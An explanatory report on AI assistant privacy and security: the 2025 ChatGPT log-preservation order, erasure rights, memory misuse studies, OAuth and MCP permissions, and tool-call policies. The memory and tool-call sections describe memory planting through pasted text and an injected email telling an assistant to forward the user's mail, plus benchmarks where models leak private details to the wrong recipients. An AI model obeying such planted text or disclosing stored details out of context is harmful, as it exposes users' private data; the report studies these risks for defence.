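In 2025, a court order overrode the deletion controls of millions of ChatGPT users for more than four months. The order arose from news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI in New York. In January, the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chat logs they might need as evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She gave the example of someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the New York Times's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the chats.

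When the publishers renewed their request in May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the chats aside voluntarily. On 13 May, the judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied to future deletions until the court decided otherwise, including those that users requested or privacy laws required. Its text made no exception for any country or type of account.

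In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would make it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it already kept. Wang (2025) left the first order in place in a second order dated 16 May. She noted that OpenAI was assuming the deleted chats resembled the rest. If people who used ChatGPT to copy articles were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying.

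At a hearing on 27 May, Wang stressed that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI then took its objection to Judge Stein. In its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that a hearing had clarified the order's scope but said the order remained "largely in place". Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

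The judges' concern about the sample was reasonable, but the order seems broader than that concern required. Keeping a random sample of deleted chats separately and comparing it with the retained chats could have tested whether the two groups differed. Wang had invited the parties to propose a way to find out.

The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under terms set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The agreement, filed on 9 October, left two groups of chats under preservation:

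- OpenAI must keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK.
- It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to more than 80 listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users are.

A chat that someone in Chicago deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist, but this agreement no longer requires OpenAI to keep one that someone in Paris deleted the same day. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the data still in dispute as dating from April to September 2025. The range probably starts in April because some chats deleted that month were still within their 30-day period when the order arrived.

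Willison (2025) thought the order might also lead businesses that paid to build on OpenAI's models to switch to providers whose retention policies no court had overridden.

### Handing over the logs

The preservation order kept chats on OpenAI's servers, and separate orders gave the publishers access to logs. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so a chat could be in the pool even if its user had never deleted anything.

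In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she thought OpenAI had not explained how this endangered users' privacy, given the court's restrictions on the use of the data. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample itself and handing over only the relevant conversations. Stein rejected that proposal on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

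In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she had not yet decided on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI.

### Erasure rights and stored memories

The GDPR's right to erasure (Article 17) also applies to stored memories. A note that a named account holder has coeliac disease is personal data, and so is a profile that mentions the disease. California's consumer privacy law also gives people a right to have personal data deleted.

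Jarin and colleagues want regulators to treat long-term memory as subject to these rights and to require "functional deletion", meaning that deleted information could no longer be retrieved or influence later answers or tool calls. This is a useful addition, because an assistant might otherwise still use the employee's diagnosis after it had disappeared from her memory page. But functional deletion would not be enough by itself, because DeLLM can mark a message as unavailable instead of erasing it, and the provider would then still hold the diagnosis. "Don't mention this again" achieves neither functional deletion nor erasure.

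The legal right also covers different material from Ohrimenko's definition. A request to erase the employee's health data would not need to include the conversion from pounds to grams, but it should include any later message in which she mentioned her illness, which Dep(m) would leave out.

Article 17 has exceptions, including one for data needed to establish or defend legal claims. OpenAI argued that the 2025 preservation order conflicted with privacy laws around the world. The October agreement released the European data from the order but left unresolved whether the exception would have covered it.

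Users also have to know what to ask for. Since the memory page can be incomplete, the employee could start by requesting access to her data, as the participants in the study by Dash and colleagues did, and ask specifically for profiles and inferences as well as saved memories. Her erasure request could then name the diagnosis instead of a single entry. The provider would have to search for the related data, which it is better placed to do because she cannot see its indexes, logs or backups.

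## Memory used in the wrong context or planted by others

Suppose the employee keeps her coeliac diagnosis in ChatGPT's memory after all, because she likes the gluten-free recipes. A few weeks later she asks for an email telling her manager she needs Thursday morning off. The draft says she has a follow-up appointment for coeliac disease. The memory is accurate and she chose to keep it, but she didn't mean to tell her manager.

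### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information, not on whether the information is secret. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) explains that those norms cover the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the "transmission principle". This principle is the set of terms on which information moves, such as confidentiality or use for one purpose.

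| Element | The chat about her diet | The email to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Coeliac disease | Coeliac disease |
| Subject | The employee | The employee |
| Sender | The employee | The assistant, writing in her name |
| Recipient | The assistant and its provider | Her manager |
| Terms | For advice on what to eat | None that she agreed to |

A rule against ever mentioning her health would fix this draft but spoil others. If she asks the assistant to write to the caterer for a company lunch, the caterer needs to know that she can't eat gluten but doesn't need her test results.

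### Interviews with disabled users

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the US about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The participants included blind people, wheelchair users, people with hearing loss, and people with chronic illnesses or mental health conditions. Seven welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining their disability again in every conversation. This matters especially to people who type slowly. The researchers warn designers to consider who would be worse off with a weaker memory.

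But assistants also used stored facts in the wrong context. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. The assistant then kept reminding them to have a caregiver loosen the cap on their water bottle, even when no caregiver was there. The same participant had set up a separate persona for nutrition advice, yet Gemini brought up their diet when they asked where to have dinner with a friend. Another participant did research for clients, and an assistant inferred that they worked for organisations they had only asked about.

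These examples are milder than the email to the manager because the information came back only to the user. Participants also differed in who they thought they were telling. Six thought mainly of the assistant in the chat, which they expected not to judge them, and disclosed more freely than they would to people. Three thought mainly of the company behind the assistant and disclosed less.

The interviewer suggested several controls, including a switch on each message to control whether the assistant remembers it. Eight participants discussed the switch, and four of them declined it. One said they could not define in advance when a fact would be relevant, which is a problem for any control that asks for a decision when a fact is saved. All five participants who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer came from reacted positively. Others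 wanted limits on how long memories last or on who can open the account. Separate memories for different parts of life got a mixed response. The study had only 12 participants, so it shows a range of views but not how common each one is.

### How often models disclose the wrong detail

The interviews cannot show how often a model would put the diagnosis in the email. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of mistake with ten invented users, who have an average of 147 personal details each. It gives a model all of one user's details and asks for a message to a particular recipient, such as a doctor, a landlord or a loan officer. Each detail could be necessary for one message and inappropriate for another. For example, one user's income belongs in a letter to a financial adviser but not in a request for a medical check-up, while the reverse is true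 of his high blood pressure.

The violation rate is the share of details that a model revealed where they didn't belong at least once in five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the messages included. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
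| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. The violation rates are high partly because they accumulate across responses, as with repeated injection attempts. A 5% risk in one response becomes about 23% over five independent ones. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. An occasional user would therefore face a much lower risk than someone who has an assistant write all their letters.

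Models usually recognised which area of a person's life was relevant but not which details within it. Telling them to protect privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 may have had an advantage on the test because it also supplied the labels for what each message should contain, by answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only labels on which all three agreed, which should limit the test to fairly clear cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that a large part of the released dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of those gaps may be ambiguous cases the researchers left out on purpose.

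Training may help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model's violation rate reached about 26% after 48 tasks, but stayed below 5% with the paper's training method. The rate counts only violations, so a model could also score well by leaving out more information of every kind.

### Gemini's emails to outsiders

The models in CIMemories only wrote messages. Jarin and colleagues, whose FORGETMENOT audit gave assistants the details of two invented people, also tested whether Gemini would send stored details to an outside email address. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the received email but not in the conversation that produced the email.

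Gemini disclosed stored details at a rate of 31.9%. Of the 83 kinds of detail, 59 (71%) leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked less often, at 10%.

This proof of concept tested only Gemini, because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own during the experiments. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had loaded the accounts with pasted text containing cues to remember it and assumed that adversarial or unintentional prompts would trigger the emails. A check on the outgoing email might have caught these disclosures, but only after the details had entered the context.

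### Memories the user never asked for

An assistant saves a memory by making a tool call, and any text in its context can influence that call. If the employee pastes in an email for a summary, and the colleague who wrote it asks the reader to keep something in mind, the assistant may treat the request as the employee's. A retrieved web page or document could have the same effect. Unlike ordinary prompt injection, which can end with the conversation, a planted memory can affect every later conversation until the user finds it.

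Jarin and colleagues measured a harmless version of this. They pasted in text about the invented users that contained memory cues, then asked for help with a task such as a summary. The table compares the share of details each assistant stored in this test with the share it stored in ordinary chats. Replika's figures are calculated from the reported averages.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats | Pasted text with cues | Change in percentage points |
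|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | +25.3 |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | +15.7 |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | +10.8 |
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | +3.6 |
| Replika | 59.0% | 47.0% | −12.0 |

ChatGPT already stored most of the details from ordinary chats, so its rate could not rise much. Claude stored none of the identifiers from ordinary chats but half of them from the pasted text. Gemini went from storing none of the sensitive life events to storing all of them, but its memory page still showed nothing, so a user with such an account could not have noticed them there.

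The pasted text also differed from the ordinary chats in length and style, so the cues may not explain the whole change. Replika's fall suggests something else also contributed. But in a smaller comparison of 12 details, most assistants stored more from pasted text than from the user's explicit requests to remember, which suggests they don't reliably distinguish pasted text from the user's requests.

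The audit planted only facts that were true of the invented users. An attacker would probably plant something false or self-serving, such as a supposed preference for a particular clinic. If the employee later asked where to get a second opinion, she might mistake a recommendation of that clinic for the assistant's own judgement. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations of such attacks on persistent memory in both research and deployment.

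### Where a control can act

A control can act before the assistant saves a memory, while the software organises stored memories, or before a memory enters a new context. The user can also keep the memory herself. These options offer different protection against memories used in the wrong context and memories planted by others.

| Control | The diagnosis in the work email | A planted preference for a clinic |
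|---|---|---|
| Rules on which conversations the assistant may remember | It never saves the diagnosis, so she also loses the recipes | Saved, unless the conversation falls into an excluded category |
| Separated stores | The diagnosis sits with her health memories, away from work | Saved, but confined to one store |
| Authorisation before retrieval | Withheld unless the task needs it and she agrees | Retrieved if it looks harmless |
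| Memory that the user holds | Absent unless she supplies it | Kept out if only she can edit the memory |

### Rules on which conversations to remember

Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about times they had wanted an assistant to forget something. They drew up 15 categories from 179 incidents. Some are familiar from privacy law, such as health and ideological beliefs, but others are not, such as negative self-image and conflicts with friends or colleagues.

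They then built FENCE, which turns the categories into standing rules. All 15 start switched on, and users can switch off any they don't need. When a message falls into a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and by default deletes it after 24 hours. The assistant can still use the information in the current chat, and the user can relax the protection for a single conversation. Users decide once for a whole class of information, which avoids the objection to per-message switches.

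FENCE depends on a language model to recognise the categories. On 1,300 test messages, its small local model found 82% of the matches that human labellers had found, and 68% of the matches it reported were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and 66% of its reported matches were correct. Both models therefore exclude a good deal that the user might have wanted to keep, and the local model misses nearly a fifth of what it should protect.

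Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory settings. With FENCE, their median rating rose from 3 to 4 for trust and from 3.5 to 4.5 for understanding what the system remembered. The drop in mental effort was not statistically significant. Under the ordinary settings, only three of the 15 found the page for managing memories by themselves. Participants also pointed out that a single sensitive remark could exclude a chat containing months of unrelated work, and that a rule about trauma could make the assistant forget a fictional character's history. The study lasted about an hour per person and did not measure how much worse later answers became.

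### Separated stores

Some people already separate their assistants' memories by hand. One participant in the disability study used different assistants for business and personal life, because sorting out mixed-up memories was harder than explaining something again.

Software can do part of this automatically. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues sort the same set of memories into subject areas or a two-level tree, which doesn't require changing the model. But sorting memories within the context is a weaker protection than blocking access to some of them, since the model may still be able to read the health section while writing to the manager.

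Separating memories can also change what they mean. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* notes that many of the memories in CIMemories make sense only alongside others, for instance because a pronoun refers to someone named earlier. If the employee had once asked about her mother's illness, an entry reading "She has had it for ten years" could end up in a different store from the entry that mentions her mother. The assistant might then attribute the illness to the employee.

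### Authorisation before retrieval

A stricter approach adds a memory to the context only after the software decides that the task needs it. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of simple filters in *PersistBench*, which tests whether models bring stored facts into unrelated answers. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. The researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a case as failed if any of three responses misused a memory, so everyday rates should be lower.

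They then tried passing on only memories similar enough in meaning to the user's request. At the strictest setting, misuse fell from 50% to 0%, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%, which is close to having no memory at all. Letting a second model choose the memories reduced misuse to 31%, while failures to make full use of helpful ones rose only from 19% to 27%.

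SP-Mem, which Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) present in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, adds the user's consent:

1. When the user reveals something private, SP-Mem replaces the exact value with a vaguer one. An income might become a range.
2. It saves the vague version in searchable memory and the exact value in a protected store, with a key linking them.
3. When a request arrives, a model decides whether the task needs an exact private value.
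4. If it does, SP-Mem asks the user, and with her consent restores only the values the task needs. Otherwise the assistant works from the vague version.

The researchers tested SP-Mem on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users. On tasks that needed only the user's preferences, it exposed an unnecessary private value in 0.33% of responses, compared with 16% when the model received the user's full history. When users refused permission, the exposure rate was only about 1.2%. SP-Mem never asked for permission needlessly, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that required private information. Those mistakes should mostly produce vaguer answers rather than leaks, since the exact values stay in the protected store.

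The loss in usefulness depended on the model. On tasks where the assistant could use whatever it needed, a judging model compared SP-Mem's answers with answers based on the full history. SP-Mem did worse at completing the task in 29% to 35% of comparisons for three models, and in 55% for Qwen3-14B. It used less than a third as many tokens as the full-history system, and it beat or tied with three existing memory systems in most comparisons.

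SP-Mem is better suited to an address or account number than to the employee's problem. If it generalised her diagnosis to "a digestive condition", the email to her manager could still reveal more than she wanted. Consent also needs to specify a recipient. If she agrees to the use of her diagnosis in an email to the caterer, the assistant should not treat that as permission to use it in one to her manager.

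### Memory that the user holds

The employee could also keep her own file of facts and preferences and give each assistant only the parts it needs. She could then change providers without starting again. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that suggests why this might appeal. In the survey, 60% of respondents chose an AI tool over a person to read them a sensitive document, provided that the tool neither kept nor shared images. Only 17% of the disabled respondents chose the AI tool if the images would go to a technology company.

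One participant in the disability study already does something similar, using ChatGPT without an account and explaining their needs again in each session. A file would reduce that repetition, but the user would still have to choose what to share. Software that made the choice would need the judgement about context that the models in CIMemories lacked. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the user's device and releasing a less revealing version for each task, though they did not test this.

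Keeping the file herself also doesn't give the employee control over copies of it. When she pastes part of it into a chat, the provider stores that text under its usual retention rules, and the assistant may save it to its own memory unless she has switched memory off. If she lets assistants update the file, a planted memory could carry over from one provider to the next, so she should approve each change herself.

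## Giving an assistant an identity and limited credentials

Memory controls limit the information an assistant has about the employee. Once she links a calendar or mailbox, the assistant can also act for her, within the limits of its credentials. Suppose she wants it to find a free morning in her work calendar for the hospital appointment. The calendar service must be able to recognise the assistant's requests and to block them later without making her change her password.

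### From the consent screen to the access token

The assistant could ask for her password, but OAuth makes that unnecessary:

1. The employee clicks "connect", and the assistant's software opens the calendar service's sign-in page in her browser. She enters her password there, so the assistant never receives it.
2. The service shows a consent screen that names the assistant and lists the scopes it wants, such as reading her events.
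3. If she agrees, the service sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived authorisation code.
4. The assistant's software exchanges this code for an access token. The service may also issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new access tokens without asking her again.
5. The software sends the access token with every request. The service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes cover the action.
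6. Access ends when the tokens expire, or when the employee or her employer revokes the grant.

A malicious program could intercept the code in step 3. To stop such a program from using the code, the assistant's software picks a long random value v before opening the browser and sends the service only a hash of it, SHA-256(v). Anyone with v can compute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover v from it. In step 4 the software must supply v itself, which a program that stole only the code doesn't have. Descope (2025), a company that sells sign-in software, explains that OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to OAuth 2.0, requires this exchange for apps that cannot keep a permanent secret.

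The access token needs protection too, because most services accept it from whoever holds a copy. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key, so a thief would need both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

Revocation also may not take effect immediately. Some services verify a token's signature themselves, without contacting the server that issued it. Descope favours this design because it avoids calls to the issuer, but a revoked token may keep working until it expires. With one-hour tokens, the assistant could read the calendar for up to an hour after the employer disabled the connection, or about 30 minutes on average if revocation comes at a random moment. For a search to fail one minute after revocation, the service must check with the issuer or use tokens that last no longer than a minute.

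### Her authority, part of it, or the assistant's own

An assistant commonly gets access in one of three ways. The employee can delegate access through an OAuth grant, she can let the assistant use her signed-in browser, which gives it her full authority, or her employer can create a separate account for it.

| | Full user authority | Delegated grant | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Her password or signed-in session | A token with limited scopes | A key or account belonging to the assistant |
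| What it can do | Everything she can do | Only what both the scopes and her permissions allow | Whatever an administrator allows |
| Log entry for a deleted meeting | The employee deleted it | The assistant deleted it for her, if the service records both | The assistant deleted it, perhaps with no record of who asked |
| How to stop it | End her sessions and change her password | Revoke one grant | Disable one account, which affects everyone it serves |
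| Who appears responsible | The employee | The log links the act to both | The assistant's owner, if the employer named one |

The first arrangement makes mistakes hard to investigate. If the assistant deletes a meeting through the employee's browser session, she may be unable to prove that she didn't do it. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's August post on agent identity, notes that this uncertainty creates legal and privacy problems for payments and shared medical information.

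An assistant with its own identity can work overnight or serve a whole team, but it can also become a confused deputy. If a scheduling assistant can open every calendar in the company, a junior employee could ask it what is in the director's diary. The software should therefore allow only actions that fall within both sets of permissions:

allowed actions = P(assistant) ∩ P(person asking)

This requires the assistant to pass on the identity of the person asking, and the calendar service to check it.

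In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a stated purpose and a named human owner. The identity stays the same from task to task, but any extra privileges expire when the task ends. Microsoft wants logs to record the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time and the user the agent acted for. A shared reference number should connect the assistant's step to the calendar service's own record.

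Microsoft sells identity-management products, so it benefits if customers decide that every agent needs a managed identity. But its advice on logs is sound whichever product a company uses. A record of the model's answer, "I've cleared your Thursday", does not show which meetings the software deleted or with whose permission.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an MCP server offers functions such as "search calendar", and an MCP client inside the assistant's software calls them. A separate authorisation server handles sign-in and issues tokens. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol version released on 28 July.

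| Matter | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Using authorisation at all | A server may run without it | Optional |
| Where a token works | The client names the server it wants a token for, and the server rejects tokens meant for any other | Required |
| Passing tokens on | A server may not forward the client's token to another service | Required |
| Who answered the sign-in request | The client compares the issuer named in the reply, if any, with the one it expected | Required |
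| Amount of access | The client requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Refresh tokens | The authorisation server decides whether to issue them | Left to the service |
| Names and meanings of scopes | The specification defines none | Left to the service |

The "required" rows apply only to developers who implement this kind of authorisation. Programs on the user's computer often connect to the assistant directly, and under the specification they should instead take credentials from their environment, such as the machine's settings. @IT reports that NIST is concerned about long-lived keys left unencrypted in configuration files and about local agents that run with all the permissions of the user's account.

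The rule against forwarding tokens protects services behind the MCP server. If the server passed the employee's token to the calendar service, that service might accept a token that wasn't issued for it. The MCP server must instead obtain its own token for the calendar service.

The July version adds the issuer check. An assistant may connect to a dozen servers that rely on different authorisation servers, and a malicious authorisation server could try to make the client send it a code issued by another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that this check and the release's five other authorisation changes apply long-established OAuth practice and introduce no new concepts.

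The rules on scopes offer less protection. A server should specify to the client which scopes an operation needs. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but a careless developer could list everything the server can do, and the client would request all of it.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. If the employee first lets the assistant read her calendar and later asks it to add an event, the server refuses the second request and names the missing scope. The client should then request the new scope together with those it already had, so that earlier functions keep working. The procedure has no step for giving up write access once the event is in the calendar. Microsoft advises restoring the original permissions automatically when a task ends, but an MCP developer would have to add that step.

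An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets the employer decide which assistants may reach which servers. The employer's sign-in system confirms the employee's identity, and the server's authorisation server issues tokens without showing her a consent screen. This is more convenient for her but removes an opportunity to refuse.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* argues that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification still leaves out agent identity, delegation, audit, and decisions about individual requests. Tigera is a vendor, but the protocol's maintainers acknowledged part of this in August, when they described the current design as built around a person approving access in a browser. Their roadmap includes work on agents that act while the user is away.

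### What a scope leaves out

Permission to send mail usually doesn't limit the recipients or the subject, and a stricter scope would help only if the mail service could enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse-grained and contrast them with research systems that tie authority to particular operations.

One such system, SUDP, ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian keeps the credentials and performs the operation only if it matches that description. The employee could approve a message to one address, and the assistant would never hold a token that could send mail to anyone else. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST has highlighted, similarly lets software request more specific permissions than a scope name can express.

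An assistant with permission to message only one recipient can still reveal too much to that recipient, so the software still needs to check individual calls. Finer permissions may also produce more consent screens, which could worsen users' habit of approving them without reading. @IT reports that NIST points to work on a "flight plan", in which the user approves the limits of a task in advance and the system stops the agent if it exceeds them. This seems better suited to a routine job, such as rescheduling an appointment, than to open-ended research whose steps aren't known beforehand.

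Narrow scopes can also add up to broad access. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection looks low-risk on its own. In the employee's case, an assistant could infer a long illness by combining recurring gaps in her calendar with hospital letters in her mailbox. Microsoft recommends reviewing an agent's permissions together, because no single consent screen shows the combination.

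### Files the employee never knew she could open

Many workplace assistants can search whatever their user can open. Suppose a manager saves a salary spreadsheet in a shared folder and accidentally makes it available to the whole company. It stays private only because nobody looks for it. Then an employee who has never seen the file asks the assistant how much colleagues usually receive for relocating, and the assistant finds the spreadsheet and quotes their pay. The assistant has used only her permissions, and the file service has enforced them correctly.

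Excess permissions of this kind seem common. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports on a study by Cyera Research and Oso, which sells tools for managing agents' permissions. The study examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, or about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, workers did not use 96% of the permissions. They opened only 9% of the sensitive data they could access, and 31% of workers could modify or delete data.

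Oso benefits from the conclusion that companies grant too much access. The 90-day window also counts permissions for annual tasks as unused, and some workers may have been away or inactive. Among users who took any action, 17% of permissions were used. That is less extreme than the headline figure, but it still leaves most access unused, which matters more once an assistant can search everything that access covers in seconds.

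The study's reporters suggest starting agents with read-only access. That would prevent the assistant from deleting the salary spreadsheet, but not from reading it. To prevent that too, the employer would have to correct the sharing setting or limit the assistant to chosen folders. A folder limit is quicker to apply and protects against sharing mistakes nobody has found yet, but the assistant will miss useful files elsewhere. Correcting the sharing setting also protects the file from curious employees.

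### Passing permissions to a second agent

The assistant may hand part of a job to another agent. For the hospital appointment, it could ask a scheduling agent to find a free morning. Let U be the employee's own permissions, A the permissions she gives the assistant, and B those the assistant passes on. A safe delegation satisfies

B ⊆ A ⊆ U

and B should expire no later than A. If A includes reading her calendar and mailbox, B might cover only the times when she is free over the next two weeks. The scheduling agent doesn't need the titles of her meetings, and certainly not her mail.

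Cryptography can prevent B from growing. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict further but cannot widen. The calendar service signs the original token with a secret key, producing a signature s₀. To add a restriction c, such as "free times only", the assistant computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c)

where HMAC is a one-way function that takes s₀ as its key. The assistant sends the scheduling agent c and s₁ but keeps s₀. The scheduling agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't recover s₀ to remove c. When the token comes back, the calendar service recomputes the signatures from its secret key and enforces every restriction.

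The signatures do not show whether c was a sensible choice. Zhou and Zhang note that scope selection may depend on a model. If the model adds no restriction beyond "calendar only", the scheduling agent can read every meeting title and the signatures will still be valid.

Revocation has to reach the second agent as well. If the scheduling agent exchanged its permission for a separate token, and the service kept no link between the two, disabling the assistant would leave that token working. The service therefore needs to record every handover of permission. A system called VERA keeps these records as a graph and lets a shared agent retain access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This avoids disrupting other users, but it could surprise the employee if she had also connected the scheduling agent to her calendar herself, because revoking the assistant would leave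 that direct grant in place. A disconnection screen could list any agents that will keep access and offer to remove them too.

Microsoft advises companies to practise revoking an agent's access before an emergency, by disabling the agent and replacing its credentials. The rehearsal should include any agents further down the chain of delegation, because the first agent's account page may not list them. MCP's maintainers plan to standardise how agents delegate narrower authority to sub-agents, but the core specification doesn't yet include this.

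### NIST's work on agent identity

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and other companies broadly agreed that agents need unique credentials, limited authorisation and revocation fast enough to stop software. In their filings, the companies treated NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security services.

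NIST also asked for comments on the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). It drew on them for the ten principles it published on 27 October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it serves but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

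The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, so a model cannot expand its own permissions by following instructions in a document. Biometric Update reports that NIST considers several controls necessary to prevent confused deputy problems, including delegation rules, least privilege and access decisions that always give the same result for the same facts.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations in workplace and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide. NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, invites comments on a rolling basis through its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.

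Consumer accounts may be the harder case. An employer can register an employee's work assistant, name an owner and review its permissions, but nobody does this for the assistant on the employee's personal account. @IT reports that NIST considers it unresolved how consumer services should distinguish a person from an agent, and that work on the question is still at an early stage.

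## Checking each tool call and where its data may go

Once the employee has given her assistant a token that permits sending email, the mail service will deliver whatever the assistant submits in her name. Any check on individual messages therefore has to happen in the assistant's own software. Suppose she asks the assistant to reply to the hospital and propose Thursday morning. The model produces the tool call `send_email(recipient, body)`, and the software must decide whether to run it.

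### One call from proposal to log

A careful system handles the call in five steps:

1. Before the model starts, the software chooses which tools to list in its context. A model has little reason to propose a tool it cannot see.
2. When the model proposes a call, the software compares the tool's name and arguments with a policy. In AgentGuard, a system that Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, describe but do not test against attacks, a policy can also refer to the agent's identity, the target address and earlier calls in the session.
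3. The policy returns one of three decisions: allow, deny, or ask a person.
4. If the answer is yes, the software runs the function with the arguments it checked. The mail service might time out after sending the message, so each request needs an identifier that stays the same when the software retries. Otherwise the hospital could receive the email twice.
5. The software records the call, the rule that matched, the decision and the result.

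A small policy for this task could look like this:

```
show the model: read_email, save_draft, send_email

when the model proposes a call:
    if tool is read_email or save_draft:
        ALLOW
    if tool is send_email
       and recipient is exactly "appointments@hospital.example"
       and body is shorter than 1,000 characters:
        ASK the employee
    otherwise:
        DENY
```

While looking for the hospital's letter, the assistant might open a stranger's email with instructions to forward her correspondence. The table shows how the policy handles two calls, one to send her intended reply and one to send a message to the stranger.

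| Step | Reply to the hospital | Message to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The model can see `send_email` | The model can see `send_email` |
| Arguments | The address matches and the body is short | The address does not match |
| Decision | Ask; the employee reads the message and approves it | Deny |
| Execution | The mail service sends the reply | Nothing runs, and the model receives an error |
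| Log | The call, her approval and the delivery | The call and the refusal |

The policy blocks the second message without having to detect that the stranger's email is an attack. Its last line blocks anything the earlier rules do not cover, so a case the author forgot causes inconvenience rather than a leak. The word "exactly" is needed because a rule that accepted any address containing the hospital's name would also accept a lookalike that someone else had registered.

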